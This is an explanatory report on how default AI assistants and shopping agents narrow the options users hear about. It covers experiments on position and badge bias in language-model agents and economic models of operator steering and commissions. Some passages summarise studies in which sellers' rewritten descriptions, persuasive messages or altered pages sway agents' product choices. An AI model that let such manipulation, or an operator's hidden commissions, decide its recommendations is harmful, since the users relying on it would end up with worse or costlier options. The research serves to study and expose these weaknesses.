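# Default AI assistants and their control over the options users hear about

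## What is a default assistant, and where does it stand between users and their options?

A default assistant is the voice or chat assistant that a phone, speaker, browser or online shop uses unless the user picks another. Siri is the default on iPhones, and Alexa is the default on Amazon Echo speakers. The assistant's operator is the company that runs it and earns money from it. For years, people used these assistants mostly to set timers, play music and look up facts. Assistants built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can also compare products, recommend one and sometimes pay for it. Users who hand over that work see fewer of the options themselves.

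The largest assistants each have around a billion users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many use it to research products and decide what to buy. The true number may be lower, because a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes, citing OpenAI's own study. Google's Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year to pass 1 billion a month, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (October 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a person who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in few weekly ones.

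Most people who use ChatGPT installed it or went to its website, so it is not strictly the default on their phones. But once they ask it a question, it controls which options they hear about, just as a default assistant does.

A newer kind of assistant, usually called an agent, carries out whole tasks through the user's own accounts. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened them to the $20 plan on December 2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on what the user connects. Meta's competing agent, Muse, books, buys and negotiates for its users (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States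 and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October 21 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That is about a hundredth of the Gemini app's monthly audience, so far more people ask assistants for advice than let them make purchases.

### One request, from wake word to ticket

Suppose a user says "book me a flight to Denver on Friday", and fourteen flights would suit them. OpenAI advertises Dots for jobs that include travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The numbers in this example are invented, but the stages at which flights drop out are real.

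The request begins at an access point, such as a wake word, a side button, a search bar or a browser. All fourteen flights are still available at this stage, but only one assistant will answer. The device maker or browser company chose that assistant, unless the user has changed the setting. By Google's count, 63% of Gemini app users talk to it directly (Southern, 2026, *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice*). Users can reach a Dot from ChatGPT, by text message, through Slack and Teams, or in a voice call, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. An agent can also start without a request, in which case the user doesn't choose the timing or frame the question. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal.

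Next the assistant has to work out what the user left unsaid, such as which airport to leave from and whether a stop or a six a.m. departure is acceptable. It fills these gaps using what it has stored about the user, the tendencies of its language model and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model, which the user normally does not see). The operator's design therefore settles whatever the user did not spell out. If the assistant assumes the nearest airport, three flights from another airport an hour away drop out, and eleven remain.

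The operator also decides which model handles the task. Forlini reported that in November OpenAI began to send some of the Dots' tasks to models that need less computing power. Such a switch can change what the user gets. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models shop from the same eight fitness watches. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time.

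The assistant then retrieves options by querying a web index, a booking service or an airline's own site, and it can offer only what those sources return. Sellers also limit these options, because some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). An airline that did the same would be missing from the assistant's list, however low its fares. If it operated three of the eleven flights, eight would remain.

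The owner of the search index has influence at this stage too. Santesteban, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that the quality of an answer engine depends on the search system beneath it, including how much of the web that system covers, how fresh its data are, and how well it handles shops and local businesses. Google has its own large-scale system, while rivals such as OpenAI mostly depend on other companies' infrastructure, so their answers lack whatever is missing from a supplier's index.

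The assistant then ranks the candidates and cuts them to a shortlist. The best evidence on this step comes from the same shopping experiment, in which Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four and shuffled their positions at random to separate the effect of a product's place from its merits. They then fitted a standard choice model, in which a product's chance of selection is proportional to e^U, where U is the sum of the effects of position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. A place in the top row added 1.224 to U for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.045 for GPT-4.1 and 0.344 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given two identical products in the same column, Claude Sonnet 4 was therefore about 3.4 times as likely to choose the upper one as the lower one (e^1.224), GPT-4.1 2.8 times and Gemini 1.4 times.

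Among the staplers, the agents never selected Amazon Basics or Arrow. Explicitly telling the agents to ignore a product's position did little to reduce the effect of position. These models are from 2025, and current ones may behave differently. One update to Gemini during the study reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. But the ranking probably still depends on the model and on the order in which a website lists the products, neither of which the user controls.

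If three flights remain, the assistant must then fit them into an answer. A written answer can show all three in a small table, while a spoken one has room for perhaps one or two, and the operator decides which format to use and how much to say. The answer can omit details as well as flights. If the assistant offers a nonstop at 9:40 for $212 and asks whether to book it, the user does not learn that a flight two hours later costs $150. Zac and Gal, who ran an experiment on shopping with chatbots, describe how chatbots combine steps that used to be separate into one recommendation. Previously, a search engine found the reviews, an influencer gave an endorsement and a marketplace ranked the goods, and consumers could decide how much weight to give each.

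The last stage is the purchase. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States on November 13, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, as Steele describes. On December 2, OpenAI extended Wallet to US subscribers on the $20 plan and let Dots sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The sale can still fail if a website blocks the agent by accident or its fraud checks don't recognize the payment as legitimate.

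The approval step lets the user reject the flight on the screen, but it doesn't show them the other thirteen. OpenAI intends to eventually give the agents more control over purchases, so users may lose even the ability to reject a flight.

### Choice sets, consideration sets and steering

The fourteen flights are the user's choice set: all the options that would meet the request. The consideration set is what the user actually hears about and weighs, in this case a single flight. If u measures how well a flight serves this user, and the user picks the best flight on offer, the cost of the narrowing is

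loss = u(best flight in the choice set) − u(best flight in the consideration set).

The loss is never negative, because every flight in the smaller set is also in the larger one. If the assistant names the flight the user would have picked from all fourteen, the loss is zero and the user saves some time. But the user cannot calculate the loss, because the first term depends on flights the user never saw.

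A user's loss can come from an error, a blocked website or a model's tendency to favor the top row. Steering covers only cases where an operator recommends an option because it earns the operator money, although another would serve the user better. Self-preferencing means ranking or recommending the operator's own products above rivals' for reasons other than how well they serve the user.

Steering and self-preferencing overlap, but either can occur alone. An operator with no travel business is steering, but not self-preferencing, if it recommends a $260 flight over an equally good $210 one because the airline pays it $15 per ticket. If an operator runs a booking site and always lists it first, even when a rival site sells the same seat at the same price and on the same terms, it is self-preferencing. The rival loses business, but the user is no worse off on that ticket. An operator that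 lists its own product first because it is the best one for the user is doing neither.

Both practices stem from a conflict of interest, in which the operator gains from a recommendation that is worse for the user. The conflict exists whether or not the operator acts on it.

### Four ways to earn from the outcome

Some of an operator's income, such as a $20 subscription, stays the same whichever flight the user takes. Four other sources of income depend on what is recommended or on who gets to recommend it.

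An assistant's operator can sell its own products. Amazon's shop includes an AI shopping assistant, Rufus, and Zac and Gal observe that its advice is often the first recommendation a shopper sees. Amazon also sells goods under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside those of other sellers. This gives Amazon an opportunity to favor its own goods, but it does not prove that Rufus favors them.

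A default assistant can also take commissions. Sunny K S reported in *Meta's Muse AI*, after the company's October earnings call, that Meta plans to charge fees on transactions Muse helps bring about and that Zuckerberg expects businesses to pay them. Most people would use Muse for free, but agents are expensive to run, and Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta would seek revenue "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook". OpenAI, by contrast, takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, according to a CNBC report cited in Owen (2026), *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*.

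Advertisers pay the operator for prominence. Google earns advertising revenue from search, and more than 1 billion people a month use AI Mode, its conversational version of search, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Rijo reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is bringing agents to Search next, with monetization to follow. Zac and Gal write that other companies with conversational recommenders are experimenting with ads inside the results. Meta, however, has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. Allouah and colleagues found that the agents they tested were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag on the shop's page. An ad that works on a human shopper can therefore backfire with an agent, which may give sellers a growing reason to pay the assistant's operator for placement instead.

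A sponsored option is one whose seller pays the operator, either for prominence or for each sale. Products sold under Meta's planned fees would therefore count as sponsored, even if nobody called the fees advertising.

Payments for default placement differ in that they are made before any request, and the operator may be the one paying. Santesteban writes that Google has for years paid Apple, other handset makers and browser companies to make its search engine the preset choice, and that a US court has restricted these deals without banning the payments. The deals concern search, but a Google search now often opens with an AI-written answer. Santesteban, who has consulted for a client adverse to Google, argues that this makes the default worth even more, because Google can improve its answers using data from whole sessions, including follow-up questions and sometimes a purchase. An operator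 that pays for default placement has to recover the cost, and the other three sources are obvious ways to do so. The company that receives the money also has a conflict of interest, because the highest bidder may not offer the best assistant for that company's customers.

### Who becomes the default, what it shows and whom it serves

Arguments about default assistants often conflate three questions. The first is which assistant becomes the default, which depends on contracts, factory settings and habit. The second is what it shows users, which depends on retrieval, ranking and the length of the answer. The third is whom it serves, which depends on whether the ranking favors the user or the operator when their interests conflict.

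Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A company can pay to make its assistant the default, and the assistant can still give excellent advice. A user can freely choose an assistant from a screen that lists every rival and still hear about only one of fourteen available flights. An assistant that lists all fourteen may sort them by commission, and one that names a single flight may have chosen it only for the user's benefit.

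Whom an assistant serves is the hardest of these to judge from the outside, because an assistant can produce similar results whether or not it has been told to steer users. In an experiment, Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to push more expensive products, and it spent over a euro more on average than the group that used ordinary search. But people who used the standard ChatGPT or Gemini, without that instruction, also spent more than the search group. The extra money did not buy products with better ratings in any of the groups.

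## What happens to choice when an assistant gives one answer?

An assistant can narrow a user's choice even when its operator has nothing to gain from the recommendation, because a single answer is too short to include every option. Whether the user is worse off depends on how the assistant picked the answer and how much work it would have taken to look further.

### Why speech shortens lists

A shopping page shows dozens of products at once, so a shopper can skim it and move back and forth between items. A voice assistant reads out one product at a time, so the listener has to remember the first price while hearing the second. The listener usually doesn't know how many products are left, which makes it hard to judge whether to wait for another. People also find spoken options harder to tell apart than written ones, so they are more likely to accept the first one they hear.

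Alexa's shopping dialogue also pressures users to accept the first product. It names one product and asks whether to order it. The user has about eight seconds to answer and must refuse that product to hear a second, so the first offer works like a default.

A buying agent has a different reason to skip the list, which is that the user delegated the task to avoid comparing products. Memory is less of a constraint, since software can easily process a hundred listings. An agent asked to reorder printer ink, for example, may go straight to a checkout screen with one cartridge on it.

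### When one answer beats browsing

Suppose ten products would meet a request, and the value of each to the user is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the user looks at k of them and takes the best, that product is worth k/(k+1) on average. (The k values split the range into k+1 gaps, which are equal on average, and the best value lies one gap below the top.) Suppose also that inspecting a product costs the user 0.05 in time and attention. The average net gain is then

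net gain = k/(k+1) − 0.05k.

| Products inspected | Average value of the best | Cost of looking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

A person who browses does best to stop after three or four products, for a net gain of 0.60. Looking at all ten always finds the best one, but the extra effort outweighs the extra benefit.

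If an assistant names one of the ten products at random, the user nets 0.45, which is worse than browsing. If it names the best one, the user nets about 0.86. In both cases the user inspects only one product, and the answers sound the same to them.

The assistant doesn't have to be very good to beat browsing. If it compares just two random products and names the better one, the user nets 0.62. If it names the best of the ten 37% of the time and a random one otherwise, the user does as well as someone who browses three or four. A shopper can do better by deciding after each product whether to continue. The best rule is to stop at the first one worth more than about 0.68, which nets about 0.68 on average. To match that, the assistant would need to find the best of the ten about 57% of the time.

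The same arithmetic explains why people accept short spoken lists. If hearing about a product takes 0.10 in effort, twice as much as reading about it, the user should stop after two and will net only 0.47. Above about 0.17, even a second product isn't worth hearing about. Accepting a smart speaker's first offer may therefore be sensible. But the operator designed the dialogue, so it also determined much of the effort needed to hear another offer.

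The example considers one user at a time, but the change also affects how sales are divided among sellers. Suppose everyone ranks the ten products the same way, and each person browses a random three and buys the best of them. The best product then gets 30% of sales, the second best 23% and the third 18%. If everyone instead buys what the same assistant recommends, and it recommends the best product, that product's seller gets all the sales. If the assistant misjudges the products, everyone buys the same inferior one, whereas browsers' mistakes are spread across many products.

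### Half of the shoppers took the first offer

In an experiment in Switzerland, 484 people bought a pack of four AA batteries by talking to an Amazon Echo over a video call. The researchers built an Alexa shopping app that copied Amazon's own dialogue. They randomly set its first offer to either Amazon Basics or Duracell, at either 4.95 or 6.95 Swiss francs. Anyone who said no heard another offer, which the app drew at random from 35 brands and five prices in the same range. The descriptions and quantities were identical.

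Half of the participants (243) bought the first product they heard. People were more likely to buy either Amazon Basics or Duracell if they heard that brand first. They were also more likely to pay the first price they heard, and many paid 6.95 because the app offered that price first. It was the highest of the five prices, so the next offer would have been cheaper four times out of five.

Some of these people had a good reason to accept the first offer, because it was always a well-known brand, while later ones could be obscure. Among those who took the first offer, 68% already knew the brand they bought, compared with 32% of the others. Participants also received a flat 15 francs and could keep the batteries, so they may have cared less about the price than they would have in a real shop.

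People who accepted the first offer were more satisfied with their decision than people who asked for more, and more willing to let Alexa choose for them in future. The differences were small. On seven-point scales, satisfaction was 0.07 points lower and willingness to delegate 0.075 points lower for each additional product. Willingness to delegate was low to begin with, at about 2.7 out of 7.

The experiment is good evidence that the first offer influences what people buy, because the researchers assigned that offer at random. It is much weaker evidence that hearing fewer options makes people happier, because participants chose how many products to hear. Someone who disliked the first few would probably ask for more and end up less satisfied. No group shopped on a screen for comparison. The participants were 25 years old on average, and 85% had rarely or never used a voice assistant at home.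 With more practice, they might have explored further or got into the habit of saying yes.

### What Alexa offered first

If so many people accept the first offer, the rule that selects it has a large effect on sales. FoodNavigator-USA's *Bernstein explores the Amazon effect on US food retail* (2017) reports that when a customer named no brand, Alexa suggested the product with the "Amazon's Choice" label. Amazon awarded the label for high ratings, good reviews, customer service and sales. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein concluded that voice ordering gave retailers "virtually all the power".

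The consulting firm Bain & Company tested Alexa that October, and Low (2018) reproduces the results. For first-time purchases with no brand named, Alexa's first recommendation was an Amazon's Choice product more than half the time. In categories where Amazon had its own brand, Alexa recommended that brand 17% of the time, although Amazon's brands accounted for only 2% of the volume sold.

This large gap has several possible explanations. Amazon's own products may have been cheap, well rated and quick to ship, the qualities the label is meant to reward. Sales volume also reflects years of brand loyalty, which a customer who names no brand may not share. Or Amazon may have given its own products an advantage. We can't tell which from Bain's percentages, because they don't compare Amazon's products with rivals of equal price and rating.

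Suzanne Tager, a senior director at Bain, noted in Axios' *The smart speaker war is on* that Alexa also directed customers to items they had bought before. This saves time on routine purchases, but one accepted recommendation could determine what a household buys for years, even if better products appear later.

### What AI agents choose when they can see the whole shelf

The mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built hid nothing from the agents, yet the agents still concentrated their purchases on a few products. The researchers did not test human shoppers in the same shop, so their study does not show whether people would have spread their purchases more evenly.

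For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. A $40 item in the top row would sell about as often as the same item at $20 in the bottom row. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of only about 17%. GPT-4.1 favored the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the center and Gemini the right, according to a summary by Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers teach. A website can't remove the bias by rearranging its page, because a layout that helps with one agent may hurt with another. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, the order still affected the models' choices.

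The shop's own endorsement had a larger effect than most differences between products. The researchers randomly gave some products an "Overall Pick" badge. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the badge raised that rate to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike badges on a real site, which might reflect quality, these carried no information about it. Users can reduce this effect to some extent. When the researchers told the agents to prioritize price, the badge had much less influence, though some position bias remained.

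Sellers can influence the agents without paying anyone. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, then ran the same trials again. The change made no clear difference in three-quarters of cases, but in the rest the gains could be large. One mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 22 percentage points. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* found a similar effect with comparison articles of the kind that assistants retrieve from the web. The researchers applied 19 persuasion techniques to the articles while keeping the product specifications the same, and all seven models they tested, including GPT-5.4, changed their rankings.

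Newer agents are better at simple tasks with one clearly best product. Some earlier models failed at these because they treated small differences in price or rating as insignificant. But when Allouah and colleagues extended the work to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, the models still differed in what they chose and in how they responded to position.

Model updates can also shift sales abruptly. Replacing an older Gemini model with a newer one changed market shares in several product categories, although the listings were the same. Columbia Business School compares such an upgrade to a demand shock. A user whose assistant recommends a new brand cannot tell whether the brand improved or the model changed.

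The latest models also disagree with each other. In 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked leading models for recommendations in 161 product categories. They all agreed on a dominant first choice in only 28. In the other 133, the product a user hears about first can depend on which assistant answers.

### Are agents more biased than people?

Two studies from 2026 had different results. In the first, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues placed software between a shopping site and the agent to alter the page before the agent read it. They changed the order, prices and ratings of products, or added a persuasive message such as a claim that an item was scarce. In more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents, these changes affected the agents' choices far more than they affected people's. The messages influenced the agents' choices even when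 the products were otherwise identical.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five language models, over 7,000 sessions, with data on human shoppers. The models searched more extensively than people did, and a low ranking did less to deter them from inspecting a product. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list.

The two results may be compatible, because the studies look at different steps. People often stop scrolling partway down a long results page, so most never read about a low-ranked product. An agent is more likely to open that product, but when it compares several similar options, a minor cue may decide its choice. People can choose between similar options by their own tastes, while an agent with only a short request has fewer reasons to prefer one. Cherep and colleagues also found that agents treated stated preferences, such as a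 tight budget, almost as hard rules, which fits this explanation. More detailed requests should therefore lead to better choices, although an agent may rule out a good product because of a preference the user meant loosely.

Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort, or less computation before answering. In every model with a penalty for products in the middle of the list, more effort reduced it. An operator that lowers this setting to save money would therefore make its recommendations depend more on placement, without intending to favor any seller.

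### How popular products become more popular

Recommendation systems can also narrow choice over time. A generative recommender takes the ordered list of what a user has clicked, watched or bought and produces the next item, much as a language model produces the next word. It gives each past event a weight, called attention. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyzes this process mathematically and identifies several distortions that can arise without sponsorship.

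Depending on how a recommendation model encodes order, it can give recent events more weight than older ones, so a week of buying presents for a nephew might outweigh years of the user's own purchases. Popularity can also skew recommendations, because the model can turn a small difference in how often items appear into a large difference in how often it shows them. This effect grows when users follow the recommendations and the operator trains the next model on the resulting purchases, and niche products tend to disappear first.

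Suppose, for example, that two products start with 60% and 40% of sales, and the recommender shows each in proportion to the square of its share. If users buy what they see, the leader's share rises to 69%. Retraining the system on those sales raises it to 84%, and another round raises it to 96%, even though neither product has changed. The squaring rule is invented, and a real system could amplify popularity less or correct for it. Han and colleagues' analysis is also theoretical and concerns recommenders that use purchase history, although they argue that the same mechanism affects other AI agents.

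A change in where an assistant gets its data can narrow the results much faster. On July 10, 2026, ChatGPT began to rely more on product feeds for its shopping results. Profound, a company that sells analysis of how brands appear in AI answers, compared the results from the three days before the change with those from the three days starting July 10. The top ten merchants' share of the results rose from 22.5% to 41.8%, and the number of different merchants fell. Six days of data can't show whether the shift lasted. They also don't show that shoppers were worse off, since large merchants may have had lower prices or more reliable delivery.

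### The case for short answers

Many purchases don't justify much research. Someone who needs batteries for a remote control may lose more by spending ten minutes comparing them than by paying an extra franc. People who shop on a screen also already tend to look at only the first few results, which the website chooses. An assistant that reads further down the list could give one answer and still have considered more options than its user would have.

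There is some evidence that assistants do recommend products beyond the top search results. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* describes a May and June 2026 audit of Amazon's shopping assistant, which Amazon renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping that May. The auditors asked 1,963 questions that named no brand, such as "what is the best queen mattress?", and compared the 12,810 recommendations with Amazon's ordinary search results. Almost 64% of the recommended products were outside the top ten unpaid results for the matching search, and 41% did not appear on the visible results page. Only 14% had a sponsored listing on that page, and most of those also appeared there as unpaid results.

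The assistant gave a short list of between six and seven recommendations per question instead of a single answer. A shopper who used both the assistant and the search page would have seen a wider range of products than with either alone. Smaller brands could also benefit, because a product that can't reach the top of the search results might still appear in the assistant's answer.

The audit has limits. It used one US account, and its data came from Autopilotbrand.com, which helps sellers get into AI recommendations and so gains if they believe that search rankings no longer matter. The two requests also differed slightly, since the assistant had to name the best mattresses while the search page only had to list mattresses. Most importantly, the auditors measured how far the recommendations departed from the search results, not whether the products were better. In the worked example, this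 means they showed that the assistant draws on more of the options, but not whether its pick is the best of ten or closer to random.

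## Why would an operator steer its users, and what holds it back?

An operator gains from steering when an option that is worse for the user pays it more and the user is still likely to accept, but it loses if the user finds out and leaves. Economists studied this trade-off in shopping malls, search engines and financial advice long before assistants began to recommend flights.

### Two flights and one recommendation

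Suppose a trip is worth $1,000 to a user. Flight A costs $500 and pays the operator a 1% commission, while flight B costs $950 and pays 10%. The assistant names only one. The user accepts A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, and otherwise stays home.

The operator recommends the flight with the higher score, where

score = a(m + λu).

Here a is the chance that the user accepts, m is the operator's margin on the sale, and u is the user's surplus, or the value of the trip minus its price. The weight λ (lambda) is what a dollar of user surplus is worth to the operator in future business. If λ is 0.1, leaving the user a dollar better off today earns the operator 10 cents later. The scores are

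flight A: 0.9 × (5 + 500λ) = 4.50 + 450λ

flight B: 0.6 × (95 + 50λ) = 57 + 30λ.

An operator that ignores the future (λ = 0) expects $57 from B and $4.50 from A, so it recommends B. The scores are equal at λ = 52.50/420 = 0.125, and the operator steers to B whenever λ is lower. Steering earns it an extra $52.50 on average and costs the user $420, so the operator gains only 12.5 cents for every dollar the user loses.

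Showing the two flights side by side lowers a for flight B, since few people would pay $950 with a $500 ticket next to it. If a fell to 0.1, the operator would recommend A at any λ above about 0.011. But this threshold assumes that people who turn down B buy nothing. If they can take A instead, the operator risks little by listing B first. Suppose 10% then buy B and 80% buy A. The operator expects $13.50, three times what it would get if it listed A first and 90% bought it. It still has a reason to list B first, but the user's average loss falls from $420 to $45.

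Letting users learn the prices afterward raises λ, because people who overpaid can find out. Easy switching also raises λ, because those people can then leave. Suppose a steered user finds out with probability p, then leaves with probability s, and would have brought the operator V in future profit. Steering pays only if p × s × V is less than $52.50. The table shows what happens if V is $300.

| Chance of finding out (p) | Chance of then leaving (s) | Operator's expected loss | Implied λ | Recommendation |
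|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $75 | 0.18 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | $15 | 0.04 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $30 | 0.07 | B |

Because the two probabilities multiply, each change has little effect without the other. Price reports don't restrain an operator if its users can't leave, and users who think they got a good deal have no reason to switch, even when switching is easy.

### Why an intermediary might send people to the wrong shop

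An operator can profit from a poor recommendation even if the user ends up with the right product. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models a monopoly intermediary that guides consumers to two stores. Each consumer prefers one of the stores but can't tell which is which before visiting, while the intermediary can. Visiting a store takes time and effort, more for some consumers than for others. The intermediary earns money from every visit. It chooses q, the probability of sending a consumer to their preferred store first, and announces it publicly.

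If q is below 1, some people visit the wrong store, then go on to the right one, and the intermediary earns money twice. The drawback is that people with the highest visiting costs stop using the service. Some diversion is profitable if

r₁/r₂ < [F(v₁) − F(v₂)] / [(v₁ − v₂) f(v₁)].

In this formula, r₁ is the average revenue from a visit to a consumer's favorite store, and r₂ is the average revenue from a visit to the other store. v₁ and v₂ are what those visits are worth to the consumer. F gives the share of consumers whose visiting cost is below a given level, and f is its density. The numerator counts the consumers who would make an extra visit, and the denominator reflects how many would give up on the service. If visiting costs are spread evenly, the fraction equals 1, so the intermediary diverts consumers whenever the store they like less pays more.

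Hagiu and Jullien use this to explain why supermarkets put milk and bread at the back, and why articles are so hard to find in fashion magazines, which make most of their profit from advertisers. An assistant could do the same by describing a sponsored hotel before the one the user asked about.

An operator can also use diversion to push stores to cut their prices, because it sends each store more customers who aren't especially keen on that store. Consumers could in principle gain more from the lower prices than they lose in wasted visits.

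The model assumes that consumers know q, but assistants' users don't know how often they get the best option. Hagiu and Jullien point out that if consumers couldn't observe q, the intermediary couldn't sustain advice better than a coin toss. Whatever accuracy consumers expected, the intermediary would earn more by secretly providing less, and rational consumers would anticipate this. Real assistants give better advice than that, probably because users notice some bad recommendations and operators want those users to return.

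### When sellers pay for the recommendation

In the flight example, the commissions were fixed. Sellers actually choose them, and Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, work out what they would choose. Two firms pay commissions to an independent adviser, who knows more than the customer about which product would suit them. The adviser also cares about suitability, whether from conscience, fear of a fine or concern for future business. Let w be the dollar value to the adviser of selling the more suitable product instead of the less suitable one. The adviser recommends product A if the probability that A suits the customer better is at least

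½ − (c_A − c_B)/(2w),

where c_A and c_B are the two commissions. If A pays $20 more and w is $100, this cutoff is 0.4, so the commission matters only in close cases. If w is $25, the cutoff is 0.1, and the adviser recommends A even when 85% sure that B is better. A low w has the same effect as a low λ in the flight example.

Competition between sellers can remove the bias that commissions create in an adviser's recommendations. If two sellers have the same costs, they offer equal commissions, so the adviser recommends whichever product fits the customer best. If one seller has lower costs, it can afford a higher commission. Up to a point this is efficient, because the higher commission gives the adviser a reason to consider costs as well as fit.

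For the same reason, disclosing commissions has mixed effects in the model. Both firms pay lower commissions, because customers who see a high commission trust the recommendation less and won't pay as much for the product. But the lower-cost firm's commission falls more, which hurts efficiency if the adviser already cares a lot about suitability, though disclosure helps if the adviser cares little. These results depend on customers correctly working out how a commission affects the advice.

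An operator's incentives to steer users also depend on how it is paid. Inderst and Honda, in *Nonlinear Incentives and Advisor Bias*, allow firms to pay bonuses as well as a fixed amount per sale, and find that advice becomes biased even when the firms are identical. An airline might, for instance, pay an operator a bonus for reaching 10,000 ticket sales. Making advisers more liable for bad advice does little to reduce the bias in this model, because the firms respond with larger bonuses.

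Field evidence on commissions doesn't fit the theory neatly. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, studied a retirement market where two policy changes narrowed the gap between commissions on different products. Some of the changes in what customers bought were consistent with biased advice, but others were harder to explain.

How sellers get recommended first matters as much as the value of that position. In *Paying for prominence*, Armstrong and Zhou (2011) compare several ways sellers can get it. When firms pay commissions, a salesman promotes the product with the highest commission and steers uninformed customers toward the more expensive product. On a price comparison site, by contrast, customers look at the cheapest seller first, so firms cut prices to compete for their attention. Prices there are lower when searching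 is harder, because being first is then worth more.

As the battery experiment showed, many people take a voice assistant's first offer. An assistant that ranked equivalent products by price could therefore put strong pressure on sellers to charge less. If it sold the first position for commission, sellers would have a reason to offer higher commissions instead of lower prices.

### When the operator sells the product itself

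An operator that owns one of the sellers keeps the whole margin on each sale, so it has an incentive to favor that seller even if nobody pays it a commission. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) studies this case and mentions voice assistants as a market where it could become more common. In the model, some consumers can judge two sellers for themselves, and the rest rely on an intermediary that owns one of the sellers. The intermediary sends its own seller some customers who would be slightly better off with the rival.

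Whether this hurts consumers overall depends on how the favored seller responds to the extra customers. If sellers compete mainly on price, the favored one can charge more, because it gets those customers anyway. Consumers then lose both because some end up with the wrong seller and because the favored seller offers a worse deal. De Cornière and Taylor call this case "conflict."

They call the opposite case congruence, in which sellers earn more per customer when they offer something better. A free website funded by advertising is an example, if advertisers pay more to appear next to good content. Extra visitors give the favored site a reason to invest in quality, since it can spread the cost over more people. Consumers can end up better off if quality is cheap to provide and they don't much mind which site they use. Flights of similar quality fit the conflict case, while an operator's free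 maps or news might fit congruence.

An operator may also recommend its own product because it is the best one. Suppose it sells its own seat on an equally good flight for $480 and makes $70 on each sale, and 90% of users would accept the offer. The seat scores 63 + 468λ, which beats both A and B at any λ. The operator and the user both prefer this seat, and a rule against recommending the operator's own products would cost the user at least $20.

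### Can commissions pay for a free service?

Commissions can fund an assistant that many people couldn't otherwise afford. Suppose each flight request costs the operator $10 in computing. Honestly recommending flight A brings in $4.50, so the operator would lose money, but steering the user to B would bring in more than $10. A user who wouldn't have found any flight without the assistant gains $30 on average when steered to B. But someone who could have found A by searching for a few minutes is much worse off.

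However, the operator can cover its costs without steering users if it changes how sellers pay. The next table shows this for the same two flights.

| Sellers pay | Expected income from A | Expected income from B | Operator recommends A if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on A, 10% on B | $4.50 | $57.00 | λ is above 0.125 |
| 6% on both | $27.00 | $34.20 | λ is above 0.017 |
| $20 on either | $18.00 | $12.00 | always |
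| Nothing | $0 | $0 | λ is above 0 |

If the operator earns the same percentage on every flight, it still makes more by recommending the expensive one, though the difference is much smaller than before. A flat $20 fee covers the computing cost and makes A more profitable to recommend, because more people accept it. But an airline that wants more sales has a reason to offer $30, so the flat fee only works if the operator refuses higher offers.

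*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes a situation like the one in the last row, in which a general assistant compares brands and has no reason to favor one merchant's revenue. OpenAI's commission-free Wallet fits this description for now.

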